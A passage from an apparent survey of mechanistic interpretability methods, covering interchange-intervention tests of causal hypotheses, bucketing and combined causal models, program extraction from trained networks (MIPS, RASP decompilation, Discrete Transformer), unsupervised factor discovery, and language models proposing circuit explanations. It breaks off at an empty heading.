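The search in step 3 is approximate. A clique is a group in which every pair has a link, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the largest clique in a large graph. A single failed swap also disqualifies an otherwise sound group from being a clique. Li and colleagues therefore accept a group if at least 98 per cent of its possible links exist. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 possible links, so up to 99 may be missing.

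A greedy algorithm builds the groups. It runs a separate search from each of the ten inputs with the most links, adding one input at a time and choosing the one that keeps the density of links highest. Each search stops when any further addition would take the density below 0.98. The largest of the ten resulting sets becomes a group, and the algorithm removes its inputs from the graph and repeats the process on the rest. After a number of rounds set by the researcher, all remaining inputs go into a residual group.

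The classifier in step 4 can use properties that people have labelled, such as the truth values of o1, o2 and o3. It can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For SAE features, the classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. A researcher can then look at the few features with nonzero weights and try to work out what they respond to.

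### Recovering the logic function

For the logic task, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with about 117 million parameters. Each input was five solved examples followed by a row of six tokens. The value o1 is whether the third and fifth tokens differ, o2 is whether the first and last differ, and o3 is whether the second and fourth match. The trained network answered 99.7 per cent of test items correctly.

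Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis that contained only the output. DAS found a near-perfect alignment at the final position, as expected, since the network must have the answer there. It also found an earlier site, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. They chose this weaker alignment for diagnosis. Its score is close to the 0.81 that a site carrying only o3 would get.

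The search put inputs where P is false into one group and inputs where P is true into another. Agreement was high within each group and low between them. In the P-false group, the correct answer is o3, so about half of the swaps should change the answer, and agreement is evidence about the site. Agreement in the P-true group is much less informative because the correct answer is always "true". No swap there should change the answer, so even a site with no influence on the output would show perfect agreement.

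Li and colleagues then added P to the hypothesis as a variable and repeated the procedure. DAS found P almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and less well at position 78 in layer 5. They diagnosed the earlier site again and got a group in which o1 was always false. From this they concluded that P is computed from o1 and o2. In the completed hierarchy, P and o3 then give the output.

The evidence for this second split is weaker because P must be false whenever o1 is false, so swapping P between inputs where o1 is false should never change the answer. A separate alignment search for each variable supports the conclusion better, since it found o1 at the same site and o3 at the site from the first round.

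Their abstract describes the result as recovering a hypothesis "from scratch". A person still did the following:

- chose the output as the starting variable, and which imperfect site to diagnose in each round
- compared the members of each group and recognised what they shared
- turned that into a new variable with a rule, from which the next round's expected answers followed
- decided when the hypothesis was complete

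The team could easily recognise what the members share because they had written the formula that labels the data, so they could list o1, o2 and o3 for every input. GPT-2 received only tokens. Six tokens can form 15 pairs, and a researcher without the formula would not know which three comparisons to list. A classifier can find which labelled property best separates two groups, but someone has to label the right property first.

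### A hypothesis that holds at the ends of a list

The same procedure on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, started from a hypothesis researchers already knew was incomplete. The prompt contains ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", each with a different person, container and drink, and then asks who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the relevant sentence in the list and uses that position to retrieve the name. If the source asks about the second sentence and the base about the ninth, swapping the source's position into the base should make the model name the person in the base's second sentence.

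Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the last token of the question, in layer 15. The swaps worked well for sentences near the beginning and end of the list and badly for those in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had found this pattern in 2025 by scoring each position separately. The experiment tested whether bucketing would reveal it without the researchers specifying position in advance.

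Li and colleagues sampled 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and ran every pairwise swap, about 260,000. Only 24 per cent of the possible links existed. The search found a group of mostly prompts about the first three sentences and the last one, and left most prompts about the fourth to ninth sentences in the residual group.

They then trained two classifiers to select new prompts for which the hypothesis should hold:

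| What the classifier uses | IIA on the selected prompts | Density of links |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the sentence asked about | 90% | 81% |
| SAE features | 98% | 97% |

Density is lower than IIA because a link requires the swap to succeed in both directions. If one swap in ten failed at random, 81 per cent of the links would remain.

Li and colleagues take the SAE features' better score as a sign that the model's own representations encode the boundary. The better score also means that position describes the boundary only approximately. Something else about a prompt affects whether the hypothesis holds, and the SAE classifier can predict its effect without showing what it is.

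This experiment refined the hypothesis less than the logic task did. In GPT-2, the difference between the groups was the missing variable, while in Gemma it was whether the sentence is near an end of the list. Adding this as a condition limits the hypothesis to the cases where it works, but doesn't explain how the model finds a name in the middle.

### One causal model per region of inputs

A researcher can write such a condition into the hypothesis and propose a different causal model for the remaining inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger do this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes. They used DAS to test seven hypotheses at each of the model's 12 layers. Each hypothesis has one intermediate variable: x, y, z, x + y, y + z, x + z, or x + y + z.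 The last hypothesis is trivial because it doesn't include any of the steps that lead to the answer.

Up to layer 4, DAS could locate x, y and z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, it could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, the hypothesis with x + y and z as its variables scored best, but only the trivial hypothesis was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues think that x + y did better than the other partial sums because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it has seen x but not z when it processes y. They conclude that at a given middle layer, the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

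A combined causal model expresses this idea. It divides the inputs into regions and activates a different variable in each, while the variables of the other regions take a null value. Their illustration divides inputs by the size of x:

| Region | Active variable | Example input | Its value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is 1 to 3 | x + y | (2, 5, 7) | 7 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| x is 4 to 6 | y + z | (5, 5, 7) | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 |
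| x is 7 to 10 | x + y + z | (8, 5, 7) | 20 | 20 |

To find the regions in a real network, Pîslar and colleagues built a graph for each hypothesis, with the 1,000 inputs as nodes. The edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swaps between them succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds, and 0 if neither does. The hypothesis's IIA on a set of inputs is the average weight of the edges within that set.

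The researcher sets a minimum IIA, such as 0.9. For each hypothesis, the algorithm takes inputs in order of how many links they have and collects as many as it can while keeping IIA at or above the minimum. The hypothesis with the largest collection gets those inputs as its region. The algorithm then repeats this on the remaining inputs and assigns any that no other hypothesis can explain to the trivial hypothesis.

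This makes it possible to measure how much a hypothesis claims. The paper defines the strength of a combined model as

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|D|}$$

where D is the set of all inputs and Δ_trivial is the region of the trivial hypothesis. Giving every input to the trivial hypothesis achieves perfect faithfulness (the paper's word for IIA) with a strength of zero. Giving every input to a single detailed hypothesis achieves a strength of 1, usually at the cost of faithfulness. In a small example from the appendix with eight inputs and a minimum of 0.4, the algorithm explains five inputs with an IIA of 0.45 and gives up on three, for a strength of about 0.62.

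### The trade-off between coverage and faithfulness

For addition, Pîslar and colleagues examined layer 7 at minimum IIAs of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At 0.9 and above, combined models covered more inputs than any of their components. Pairing y with x + y, for example, covered more inputs than either variable alone, and combining all the hypotheses covered the most. At 0.8 the difference disappeared.

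They also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. Each has the form op1(op2(X) B op3(Y)), where X and Y are truth values, each op is either "not" or an operation that changes nothing, and B is "and" or "or". A model can solve the task by evaluating the inner expressions first and applying op1 at the end. It can also use De Morgan's laws to apply op1 to the parts before combining them, so that "not (X and Y)" becomes "(not X) or (not Y)".

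In layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than about half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. A combination of X and op2(X), the value before and after its own operation, covered 75 per cent. A combination of op2 itself and op1(op2(X)), a variable from the De Morgan method, covered 88 per cent. At an IIA threshold of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so reporting only that threshold would have made the hypotheses look like equally good descriptions of the network.

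Some improvement from combining is almost guaranteed, because the algorithm begins with the largest region that any component can explain and then adds others. The size of the gain is more informative, but several features of the experiment make it hard to judge:

- The score covers only swaps within a region. When the base and the source come from different regions, the combined model goes untested.
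- The algorithm returns lists of inputs. It supplies no rule like "x is at most 3" that would say which region a new input belongs to.
- The team trained each alignment for the logic task on 4,096 pairs, which is as many as 64 inputs can form. Many of the pairs in the score were therefore probably also in the training set.

People also wrote all the component hypotheses. The algorithm automatically selects which one to apply to each input, so it can make better use of several partial explanations, but it can't add a variable that none of them contains.

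### Can any hypothesis look good on chosen inputs?

Both methods select inputs after seeing which swaps succeed, and then report high agreement on those inputs. A sceptic can object that every hypothesis will look good on some subset, since even two inputs with one successful swap between them form a group with perfect agreement.

Very small groups can arise by chance, but large ones are unlikely to. Geiger, Richardson and Potts calculated how unlikely in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). They trained BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "pugs" and "dogs", some of them with a negation. They hypothesized that BERT first computes which word is more general, then reverses the result if the sentence contains "not". They tested every pair among 2,678 examples at one location, about 7 million swaps,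 and found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

For comparison, they imagined that each swap had a random effect, so that any two examples had a link with probability one half. Among n examples, the expected number of cliques of size k is then

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

The first factor is the number of possible groups of k examples, and the second is the probability that all k(k − 1)/2 links within one group exist. With 2,678 examples, the expected number of cliques larger than 20 is below 10⁻⁸, so chance can't explain a clique of 98. That clique also used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so its content was not random either.

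This calculation rules out noise, but not a location with no influence on the output. Swapping such a location gives the expected answer whenever base and source have the same value of the variable, so all inputs with that value will form one large, meaningless clique. Geiger, Richardson and Potts therefore accepted a clique only if it contained both possible relations between the words. Geiger and colleagues kept a similar condition when they applied the method to the fourteen-variable tree in 2021. They also ran the search on a BERT model that had not been trained on the task, to see how large the cliques would be without that training.

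The third experiment by Li and colleagues produced groups that would fail this condition. It used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from RAVEL such as "People in Paris speak". They searched layer 14, at the last token of the city's name, for a subspace that carries the city's language. They used a version of DAS that trains the subspace so that swapping it transfers the source city's language but leaves answers about the country, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone unchanged. On held-out examples, the resulting subspace had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent.

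About 10 per cent of the possible links existed. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98 per cent. The remaining cities formed a third group with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the training objectives had collapsed the representation of language into a few coarse clusters, which no longer contained enough detail for swaps between languages.

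But when both cities are English-speaking, the expected answer after the swap is still "English". The 98 per cent therefore comes from swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. A subspace with no influence on the answer would also link cities that share a language and hardly any others, and the search would find the most common languages first. The groups are consistent with either coarse clusters or a subspace that barely affects the answer. They still help diagnose the failed alignment, because they suggest that most of the successes behind the 14.3 per cent were also swaps that required no change in the answer.

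Li and colleagues answer the objection about chosen subsets with classifiers that predict which group a new input belongs to. Such prediction would fail if the groups were accidents of the sample. In the language experiment, a classifier on SAE features reproduced the grouping with 90 per cent accuracy. This makes an accident unlikely, but we would expect the same result if Llama represents which language people speak in a city. A classifier can learn a group's boundary just as easily when agreement inside the group means nothing, so its accuracy on new inputs shows only that the group is systematic. The condition from 2020 checks whether the agreement is meaningful.

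The Gemma experiment does well on both criteria. Its main group contains four positions, so most swaps inside it should change the answer, and the hypothesis reached 98 per cent on new prompts that the SAE classifier had selected. But those prompts followed the same template, so the boundary might lie elsewhere for longer lists or more varied sentences.

Small sets of inputs still pose a logical problem. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, considers a causal model with two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1. Only one of them drives the output, but the post argues that the causal theory cannot identify which one from those cases. The P-false group in the logic task has the same problem. The output equals o3 throughout the group, so the claim that a site carries the output and the claim that it carries o3 predict the same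 result for every swap within the group. Only swaps with inputs from outside the group can distinguish the two claims.

A reply to the post recommends writing the restriction into the causal model as an explicit condition. A classifier based on labelled properties can supply one, such as "the question is about one of the first three sentences or the last". The SAE classifier for languages was less helpful. Li and colleagues found that its most heavily weighted features were only loosely connected with the languages, but the pattern was obvious from the cities in each group.

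### What bucketing takes as given

Li and colleagues name two main limits. Bucketing depends on a prior description of the task and a candidate hypothesis, so they regard it as a structured search over programs rather than unconstrained automatic interpretation. Their experiments also use simple hypotheses, mostly with a single variable.

Groups would be harder to find for hypotheses with more variables, because two inputs are linked only if swapping each variable succeeds in both directions. With three variables, that takes six successful swaps. If each succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 74 per cent of pairs would be linked, below the required density of 0.98. The number of swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 10,000 prompts would need about 100 million swaps for each variable.

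Li and colleagues suggest that future work could use the structure of the groups to search systematically over candidate variables and ways of combining them. This search would replace the step in which a person now interprets each group. It would still need a set of properties to try, which for the logic task came from the formula that generated the data.

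## Program synthesis and discovery from the network's own activity

A systematic search for a better hypothesis, which Li and colleagues suggest, needs candidates to test. A computer can generate programs that solve the task without examining the network, then test each one with interchange interventions. It is easy to check whether a program solves the task, but far too many programs do. A computer can also convert the trained network's weights or activations into a program or a causal graph. The result is more likely to describe the network, though the conversion may alter the intermediate steps that an interchange intervention would test.

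### How fast a program space grows

Take the logic function (o1 AND o2) OR o3 again, and let a program be any formula built from o1, o2 and o3 with AND and OR. Its length is the number of places where a variable appears. The number of formulas of length k is

$$C_{k-1}\cdot 2^{k-1}\cdot 3^{k}$$

The Catalan number C_{k−1} counts the ways to bracket k items in pairs. Each of the k − 1 operations can be AND or OR, and each of the k places can hold any of the three variables. This gives 216 formulas of length 3, 3,240 of length 4, about 980,000 of length 6 and about 147 billion of length 10. The number of programs grows even faster with length in a language with numbers, comparisons and loops.

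These formulas compute only 18 different functions, so checking outputs cannot tell many of them apart. At length 3, four formulas match the target on all eight inputs, and all four are orderings of (o1 AND o2) OR o3. At length 4, the number of matches rises to 72. Eight of these are orderings of the rival formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), and others, such as o3 OR (o1 AND (o2 OR o3)), contain yet another set of intermediate variables.

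The usual remedy is to prefer the shortest program that fits. Short programs are easier to read and less likely to fit a few examples by accident. But a search for the shortest formula would return (o1 AND o2) OR o3 regardless of which network it was meant to explain. This formula happens to be right for the GPT-2 model that Li and colleagues trained, but it would be wrong for a network that follows the rival formula. A program's length also depends on which operations the programming language provides, and training a network does nothing to minimise it.

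### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which instead extracts the program from a recurrent neural network. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, after each item. MIPS has four steps.

1. Train the smallest network that solves the task. MIPS tries architectures of increasing size until one reaches 100 per cent accuracy on test data, then looks for a smaller one that also does.
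2. Simplify the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make as many weights as possible zero or whole numbers.
3. Turn the network into a finite-state machine, a system with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for every input. MIPS groups the hidden states into clusters and gives each cluster a label made of bits or whole numbers.
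4. Find formulas that reproduce the tables, a task known as symbolic regression, and insert the shortest ones into a Python template.

In step 3, the labels come from the geometry of the clusters. If the hidden states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can label. In the resulting program, one bit is the digit to write and the other is the carry, which is 1 if the previous carry and the two new digits add up to more than 1. MIPS found this method, which is taught in school, without being given it.

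MIPS still relies on a preference for short programs. Four clusters can be assigned to the four combinations of two bits in 24 ways, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The meaning of the variables therefore depends on program length. Three bits would allow 40,320 assignments, and four bits about 21 trillion.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or whole numbers, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given example lists and three attempts, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison doesn't reflect current language models, but it showed that a network can yield a program that a language model of the time did not guess from examples. The choice of tasks also favoured MIPS, since the team had dropped every task that its recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly.

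MIPS failed mainly where the hidden states did not form clean clusters. When the task was to compute the difference between two absolute values, the table had a few wrong entries, so no simple formula matched it exactly. On tasks whose answer is the most frequent number, the network used a continuous quantity that could not be reduced to a limited set of states. MIPS found a program for running sums modulo 3 but for none of the moduli from 4 to 8.

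Synthesis produced two programs from a network that returns the sum of the last five numbers in a list. With the simplifications of step 2, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Without those simplifications, it has five variables and constants such as 472 and 190, and one variable holds 483 minus the answer. Both programs give the right outputs. Because the simplifications essentially change only the coordinates of the hidden state, each program should also pass interchange interventions when aligned with its own coordinates. The choice between the programs would then depend only on readability, whereas the two logic formulas predict different results for some swaps.

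### Programs from ordinary transformers

Modern language models are transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel. Their attention heads move information between positions, and their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each position. RASP, a programming language from 2021, has operations that correspond to these parts. "Select" determines which positions to read, "aggregate" combines their contents, and element-wise operations work on one position at a time.

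Compiling a RASP program into a transformer is easier than recovering a program from one, and the Tracr compiler has done it since 2023. But compiled networks are unusual. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they use only hard attention, which selects positions instead of blending them, and often have more layers than they need. Recovering a program from a compiled network is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a network trained on data.

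Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) obtained the strongest results on such networks in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers, and first rewrote each network as a RASP-like program without simplifying it. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, so the total can be split by the route each contribution took through the layers. Each route becomes a variable in the program. The number of routes grows exponentially with depth, and the program for one four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines.

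The rewriting is exact only if the network's layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. Huang and colleagues therefore made this replacement. They then pruned the program by training a gate on each connection to either keep it or replace it with a constant, under a penalty that favoured fewer connections. Finally, they tried to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with operations from a hand-written library, such as "choose the position before this one". They called a decompilation successful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, the program gave the same answer as the network at every position that counted in training.

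The four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. After pruning, its program had three lines, which measure how often each character occurs, use these frequencies as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. The program for a one-layer network on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

The program extracted from a network that copies strings without repeated symbols first records, at each position, which symbol came before it. It then finds the position whose record matches the symbol it has just written, and writes the symbol at that position. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and it has just written 23, it finds the position marked "preceded by 23" and writes 6. Researchers had already described this pattern in language models as an induction head.

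Success depended on whether the network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training. The team trained on lengths up to 50 and tested up to 150:

| Tasks | Networks that generalise to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Networks that do not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

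The table counts each task once, using the network that generalised best. The five generalising networks that could not be decompiled failed because their layer normalisation could not be made linear. The link between generalisation and successful decompilation is also weaker than the first row suggests. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs more than once, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

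Those seven networks had the same architecture and training settings, yet they yielded four different programs. No single program can describe all seven, which is direct evidence against relying on the shortest program for a task. On other tasks, the programs agreed even when the wiring differed. Ten networks that find the most frequent character had seven different pruned graphs but the same program. That program does not record which layer or attention head performs each step.

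### A transformer built to be read

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of reverse-engineering an ordinary one. Its Discrete Transformer stores single numbers instead of large vectors and never adds new results to old ones, so every intermediate value stays separate. Each attention head must copy a number from one position, and each small MLP can usually read only two numbers. Training begins with soft choices about which numbers to read and gradually makes them definite.

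After training, a statistical check classifies each attention head by whether it attends a fixed number of steps back or selects the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each MLP, and a program assembles the pieces by working backwards from the output.

On 24 whole-number tasks, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, the extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20, compared with 21 in the published MIPS results. The team had left out tasks whose rules its formulas could not express. The programs also solved, with small errors, five tasks involving continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. The method therefore improves on MIPS more in the range of values it can process than in the number of tasks it solves.

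Zhang and colleagues also changed which algorithm the network learned. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers x and y, the network normally used an MLP to compute x plus the amount by which y exceeds x, if any. When they removed the MLPs, an attention head picked out the larger number directly. In a task about a spring, the network usually learned

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

where x_t is the current input and y_t the output. When they hid the two previous outputs, it learned y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}. Substituting the first rule's own expression for y_{t−1} gives the second, so the two always agree once they start from the same values. But a swap that changes only y_{t−2} affects the first rule and leaves the second alone.

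The last step of the extraction can hide such differences. In a task that asks whether exactly one of two bits is 1, an MLP computed roughly 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61, and the output combined this value with the two bits. Algebra reduces the whole program to x + y − 2xy, which is correct but has no variable for the value the MLP computed. The unsimplified program is therefore worth keeping for interchange-intervention tests of the network.

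### Finding variables without a program

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, object to proposing candidates one by one. Testing a long list takes a lot of computation, and nobody can write the list for a system people do not understand, such as a network that predicts how proteins fold.

The method learns a causal graph from activations, assuming that neurons influence one another only through a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. Each factor summarises the neurons that feed into it, and the neurons after it respond only to that summary. The factors then serve as the variables of a high-level causal model.

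Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 are in one layer, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 are in the next. Factor Z1 receives input from neurons 1 and 2 and influences neurons 4 and 5. Factor Z2 receives input from neurons 2 and 3 and influences neurons 5 and 6. In the matrix A below, rows stand for neurons 1 to 3, columns for neurons 4 to 6, and an entry of 1 means that the row's neuron influences the column's neuron:

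$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\diamond\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The tall matrix records which neurons feed each factor, and the wide one which neurons each factor influences. The symbol ⋄ means matrix multiplication in which any total above zero counts as 1. A has low rank when it needs few factors compared with the number of neurons. With 96 neurons and three factors, A has 9,216 entries, while the two smaller matrices have 576 in total.

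A graph like this could have several factorisations. For example, splitting Z1 into two identical factors would leave A unchanged. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that responds only to it. In this graph, neurons 1 and 4 are anchors for Z1, and neurons 3 and 6 are anchors for Z2.

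The anchors can be identified from A, so nobody has to know them in advance. Neuron 2 feeds both factors, so its row contains all the ones in neuron 1's row plus others. The rows that contain no smaller row, those of neurons 1 and 3, belong to anchors and show which neurons each factor influences. The smallest columns, those of neurons 4 and 6, show which neurons feed each factor. The anchor assumption is weaker than the requirement in earlier work that each neuron belong to only one high-level variable, which neurons 2 and 5 violate.

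### What the theorems and experiments establish

Saulus and colleagues prove four main results:

- If neurons really do interact through factors, the model over the factors is a valid causal abstraction of the network. Fixing neurons and then computing the factors gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the factor model.
- With anchors, the factorisation of A is unique, apart from the numbering of the factors.
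- The values of a factor can be known only up to a relabelling. If each factor is a linear function of its neurons, the relabelling can only stretch, flip or shift the scale.
- If the learned rules are smooth enough, the average mismatch between the learned factor model and the real system has a limit that falls as training improves.

The changes in the first result differ from interchange interventions. Fixing neuron 1 alters the rule for Z1, but Z1 still depends on neuron 2. An interchange intervention would instead set Z1 to the value it has on another input and leave Z2 alone.

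The team tested the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, all of which had anchors. The score is the average correlation between the learned and true factors after matching them up, so perfect recovery scores 1. The score averaged 0.83 over 13 settings in which the rule from variables to factors, the rule from factors to variables, or both were linear. One of the best settings, with 64 variables and 6 factors, scored 0.93. Randomly rotating the learned factors reduced that score to 0.64, so the method had found the individual factors and not just the space they span. Results varied considerably between simulated systems, even though the assumptions held and the number of factors was known.

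Saulus and colleagues trained five networks with 96 hidden neurons to decide whether numbers up to one million are divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The researchers recorded the networks' activations on new numbers, fitted a model with three factors, and compared the factors with the concepts they expected to find. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships averaged 0.72 for these concepts and 0.07 for unrelated ones, such as divisibility by 7.

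The unrelated concepts are an easy comparison to beat, because divisibility by 7 is independent of divisibility by 6. The correct answer alone has a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3, so a factor that carried only the answer would also score well above 0.07. The evidence is stronger for divisibility by 2, with which one factor had an average correlation of 0.80. The score for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32. The networks may use another method for that part, as the team acknowledges, or the factor model may have missed it.

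### From extraction to an interchange test

All four extraction studies stop before interchange interventions. They check the result in other ways, and each leaves some of the interpretation to a person:

| Method | Check on the result | What a person still has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Program's answers on test data | Meaning of each bit or number |
| Decompilation to RASP | Agreement with the network's answers after pruning | Operations that match nothing in the library |
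| Discrete Transformer | Program's answers and numerical error | Meaning of each intermediate formula |
| Factor discovery | Fit to activations, then correlation with expected concepts | Every factor |

Huang and colleagues go further than comparing answers by pruning parts of the network and measuring the effect. This shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce the answers, but not that each does what the program specifies.

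For MIPS, an interchange test would take little extra work because the program comes with an alignment. Each bit is a label for clusters in the hidden state, so a researcher knows where to intervene without a DAS search. In the binary adder, suppose the base has no carry and is about to add the digits 1 and 0, while the source has a carry at the same point. Moving the base's hidden state to the cluster with the base's output digit and the source's carry should make the network write 0 instead of 1. The program can compute the expected answer for any number of such pairs.

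The test would work even if nobody knew that the bit was a carry, since a variable's name doesn't affect how the program runs. Names matter for understanding the result and predicting what the network will do outside the test data. In the adder, a person recognised the carry from the formula. Interpretation is harder for decompiled transformers, where the library accounted for only 34 per cent of the select operations and 19 per cent of the MLPs, and people had to interpret the rest from plots of their inputs and outputs.

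Saulus and colleagues fitted their model of a network that tests divisibility by 6 to the hidden neurons alone, so it would need another rule, from its factors to the network's yes-or-no answer, before it could supply expected answers. They leave experiments that intervene on the factors to future work. To interpret the factors, they also had to list divisibility by 2, divisibility by 3 and the sum of the digits as possible concepts. For a network that predicts protein folding, a person or a language model would have to supply a list of possible concepts.

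## Language models as proposers

Language models can suggest the concepts that extraction methods leave to a person, and they can write code and run experiments to check their suggestions. Their accounts of a network take three forms:

- a role label, which describes what one component does, such as "detects the letter x"
- a causal graph, which shows which components influence which others
- an executable causal model, which also has rules that compute each variable, so that a computer can run it and intervene on it

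Most systems that use language models to explain networks produce role labels or graphs. These aren't enough to compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which requires an expected answer for each swap. Only an executable causal model gives an expected answer for any swap of its variables. PSI, Muratore and Mathis's method, is a partial exception because a person declares the expected output directly.

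### Turning role labels into a model

One network studied in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reads a sequence of letters and returns, at every position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c x a" it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Two components compute these fractions. An MLP in the first layer, labelled "indicator", detects whether the letter at its position is an x. An attention head in the second layer, labelled "aggregator", combines information from all the positions so far.

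These labels are correct, but they don't predict a number. By the team's definition, an aggregator can produce a count, a fraction or some other accumulated value. A causal model needs exact rules:

$$I_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if letter } i \text{ is x}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad F_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}I_i$$

The alignment places I_i, the indicator at position i, in the MLP's output at that position, and F_t, the fraction at position t, in the attention head's output.

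Take "a x a x" as the base and "x a a a" as the source. At the last position, the base gives 2/4 and the source gives 1/4. The base's indicators are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the source's are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Swapping one indicator at a time gives these expected answers:

| Indicator swapped | Base's indicators after the swap | Expected answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3/4 |
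| Second | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| Third | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2/4 |
| Fourth | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 |

The swap at the first position is the strongest of the four tests because it is the only one whose predicted answer differs from the answers for both inputs. The model also predicts the rest of the output, since changing the first indicator from 0 to 1 raises the fraction at each position t by 1/t. The sequence 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 therefore becomes 1, 2/2, 2/3, 3/4.

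Writing the rules down can also expose a mistake that is easy to miss in prose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, described the attention head as computing the running fraction while attending preferentially to positions with an x, but the head attends evenly to all positions so far. Khan and colleagues use this description as their example of a partially correct answer. If its claim about attention became a rule that gives each x twice the weight of any other letter, the rule would give 4/6 instead of 2/4 on the base input, which has two x's and two other letters. Checking the rule by computer on ordinary inputs would rule it out before anyone ran a swap.

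### Graphs without rules

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automatically produces labelled causal graphs. It starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal part of a network contributed to an output. The system uses gradients to find the MLP neurons that contributed most to the most likely next tokens. For each neuron, it records which input tokens drive it and which outputs it promotes, then clusters neurons with similar records.

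A language model then writes several candidate labels for each cluster. Another model predicts the cluster's record from each label alone, and the system keeps the label whose predictions correlate best with the measurements. On eight clusters that researchers had assembled by hand, the automatic labels described inputs about as well as an expert's labels (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and described outputs better (0.81 against 0.65).

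In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included a cluster of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas". Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent, so the cluster affects the answer.

Suppose a researcher copies this cluster's activations from a question about Oakland. A reader of the graph would probably expect "Sacramento", but only from their own knowledge of geography. Arora and colleagues calculate the graph's edge weights by holding the network's non-linear parts at their values for a particular input, so the weights don't provide a rule for other inputs. An executable model would need a variable for the state, a table of state capitals and the claim that this cluster represents the state.

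*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to sort the 50 most influential features for a prompt into groups and name each group. The model is instructed never to create a group for a grammatical or structural pattern. This restriction makes the graph easier to read, but it could remove variables that a causal model needs. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Gemma, for instance, the hypothesis depended on the position of a sentence in a list.

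### HYVE

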